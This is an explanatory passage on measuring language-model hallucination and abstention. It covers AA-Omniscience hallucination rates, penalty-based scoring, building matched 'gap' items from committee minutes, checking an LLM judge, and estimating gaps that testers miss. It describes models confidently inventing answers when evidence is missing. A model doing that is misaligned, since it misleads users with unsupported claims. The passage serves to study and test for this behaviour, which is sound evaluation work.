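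Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third with 8%, which shows that a model can score well on this measure without answering many questions correctly. If a model answered 5% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 8%, it would get 7.6% of them wrong, and its net score would be negative.

If Claude Fable 5.2 gave no partially correct answers, it answered 91% of the questions, and about 13% of those answers were wrong, even though its hallucination rate was 57%. The 13% figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but the hallucination rate is more useful for testing for gap-filling because it covers only the questions the model couldn't answer correctly.

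Which model is best depends on how harmful an error is. The table below compares Claude Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, so it gets 2% of all questions wrong.

| Penalty per error | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 32 |

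With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2 would do worse than a model that never answered. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the penalty.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks that it uses to rank models. In an earlier version of the Index, accuracy and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%, VentureBeat reported. By June 2026, accuracy had a weight of 8% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) had a weight of 4%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The weights are now 10% and 5%. A leading ranking therefore gives some credit for abstaining, although accuracy now counts for twice as much as the non-hallucination rate.

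Combining the measures this way can lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 90. The two parts of the test add 7.9 and 2.14 points to its Index score, or 10.04 in total. If the model then correctly answers ten of the questions on which it abstained, with no other changes, its accuracy rises to 80%. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because its 120 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. The total falls to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is always the total number of questions.

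Developers can lower the hallucination rate a great deal without waiting for every benchmark to change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview once had the highest net score on the first version of the test, with an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Two Gemini 4 models now have hallucination rates of 4%. The exact drop is uncertain because the test questions have changed, but that change is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

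### Building the test items

AA-Omniscience measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained, but not whether the model detected a gap. Every question has an answer, and the test doesn't establish whether a particular model ever had the evidence for that answer. A tester who wants to find out whether missing evidence changes a model's reply has to control that evidence.

Suppose a committee's minutes include the line "The committee voted 5–2 to replace the boiler." The tester deletes this line and asks the model, "How did the committee vote on the boiler?"

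The tester first needs to confirm that the gap is real. The treasurer's report, further down, might mention the vote or list the cost of a new boiler. Clinical notes often repeated facts in this way, which made them hard to delete completely. A good check is to give the shortened minutes to people who haven't seen the original. If they can work out the answer, the item belongs with the answerable questions. The tester should also turn off web search, in case the full minutes are online.

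Each gap item then needs a matching version that includes the evidence, like the matched sources in CROWN-QA. Here, that version is the minutes with the vote restored. To keep the two texts the same length, the tester can delete an unrelated line from the intact version. The model should see the two versions in separate conversations so it can't compare them.

The test should also vary how questions are worded. "How did the committee vote on the boiler?" presupposes a vote, while "Do the minutes record a vote on the boiler and, if so, what was the result?" doesn't. Models often explained invented terms that they would have said didn't exist if asked directly, so a test with only one wording could give a misleading result.

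The tester should also run every version with and without an instruction to answer only from the minutes and to say if they don't contain the answer. Such an instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims in Mohammadi's pilot. If it also works here, the model can detect the gap but doesn't act on it by default; otherwise, the model may be unable to detect it. With two versions of the minutes, two wordings and two prompts, each item requires eight runs.

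The tester can also check whether the model notices the gap, separately from whether it declines to answer. In a new conversation, the tester asks whether the incomplete minutes contain enough information to answer the original question. The tester should ask the same about the intact minutes, in case the model always reports a gap. This separates cases where the model missed the gap from cases where it could report the gap but still invented a vote.

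*I-CALM* uses another prompt, which asks the model to add its best guess and its confidence in that guess if it replies "I don't know". If the guess is right and the evidence was present, the model was probably too cautious. A clearly labelled guess doesn't count as confident gap-filling when the evidence is missing.

### Checking the judge

The tester has to decide which replies count as abstentions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* accepts only the exact reply "IDK". This makes scoring easy, but it would penalise the more helpful reply that the minutes seem to be missing a line. Most researchers use another model to judge free-form replies.

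The judge needs clear rules for mixed replies. In one example that Jackson and colleagues give their judge, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The judge should mark this as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer. A tester measuring knowledge would mark it differently from one measuring confident errors.

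A test also needs a rule for replies that the judge can't classify. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, leaves such replies out of its AbstentionBench scores but counts them as failures to abstain on multiple-choice questions. If many replies are unclear, the choice of rule could change the ranking, so a tester should report their number.

Before relying on the judge, the tester should label a sample of each model's replies by hand, without knowing which version of the minutes the model was given. The judge shouldn't be told the version either, since the expected result might influence its decision. If the judge must also decide whether a reply correctly names what is missing, the tester should give it the deleted line, because models are poor at finding omissions unaided.

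The hand-labelled sample also allows a correction for the judge's errors. Let s be the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises, and f the share of other replies that it mistakes for abstentions. If r is the model's true abstention rate, the judge will report

observed rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

and therefore

r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For example, if s is 90%, f is 10% and the judge's measured abstention rate is 74%, the true rate is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 80%. The values of s and f may differ between models, because some models' hedging is harder to classify.

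### Scoring answerable and gap items together

The table shows how three hypothetical models might do on 100 answerable items and 100 gap items. One always answers, one always abstains, and one can usually tell the two kinds of item apart.

| | Always answers | Always abstains | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 90 | 0 | 85 |
| Answerable: wrong | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Answerable: abstained | 0 | 100 | 10 |
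| Gap: invented an answer | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Gap: abstained | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Score: one point per right answer | 90 | 0 | 85 |
| Score: also one point per abstention on a gap | 90 | 100 | 175 |
| Score: one point per right answer, minus 3 per wrong or invented one | −240 | 0 | 40 |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 87% |

If only right answers count, the model that always answers ranks first, although it invented an answer for every gap. If each abstention on a gap also earns a point, the discriminating model ranks first, but this score depends on the proportion of gap items in the test. With 300 gap items instead of 100, the model that always abstains would get 300 of the 400 points.

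With a penalty of 3, only the discriminating model scores above zero. At a 90% threshold, the penalty would be 9 and its score would be 85 − 9 × 15 = −50. A model that can usually detect gaps may still make too many errors for a use where mistakes have very serious consequences.

The harmonic mean in the last row, which *Dr. No* uses for AbstentionBench, combines A, the share of answerable items the model got right, with G, the share of gap items on which it abstained:

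harmonic mean = 2AG / (A + G)

The combined score is zero if either share is zero, so a model can't get a good score by always answering or always abstaining. But it treats a wrong answer to an answerable question the same as an abstention. The discriminating model abstained on ten answerable questions, and it would still score 87% if it had answered all ten wrong. A tester should therefore publish the counts in the first five rows along with any combined score.

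A test with only 100 gap items gives an imprecise estimate. If a model abstains on 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true abstention rate is about 83% to 94%. Rerunning the same items would measure the model's consistency, but testing how well it handles other gaps requires new items. If the test uses a cutoff, such as a minimum confidence for answering, the tester should choose it on a separate set of items, as *Dr. No* does.

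### Gaps the tester hasn't noticed

Testers can only write gap items about information they know is missing. If they overlook a gap, they put the question in the answerable set with a wrong or unsupported answer in the key. Suppose the committee voted to replace the boiler and reversed its decision a week later, but the minutes of the second meeting are lost. The tester would enter "yes" in the key for "Is the committee going to replace the boiler?", and a model that correctly replied that it would need to see later minutes would lose a point.

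A tester can find some questions wrongly labelled as answerable by reading the models' abstentions before counting them as errors. If several models abstain for the same reason, the question probably has a problem. This check only finds gaps that at least one model reports. For example, if the models and the tester all wrongly assume that a set of minutes is complete, the tester will mistake their agreement for success.

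Two reviewers working independently can help estimate how many gaps remain. If one finds 20 gaps in a set of documents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two reviewers have found 25 different gaps, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that a gap found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, some gaps are easier for everyone to spot, which makes the estimate too low. The undercount is worst for gaps that neither reviewer could have found, such as the missing views of farm labourers whose letters nobody kept.
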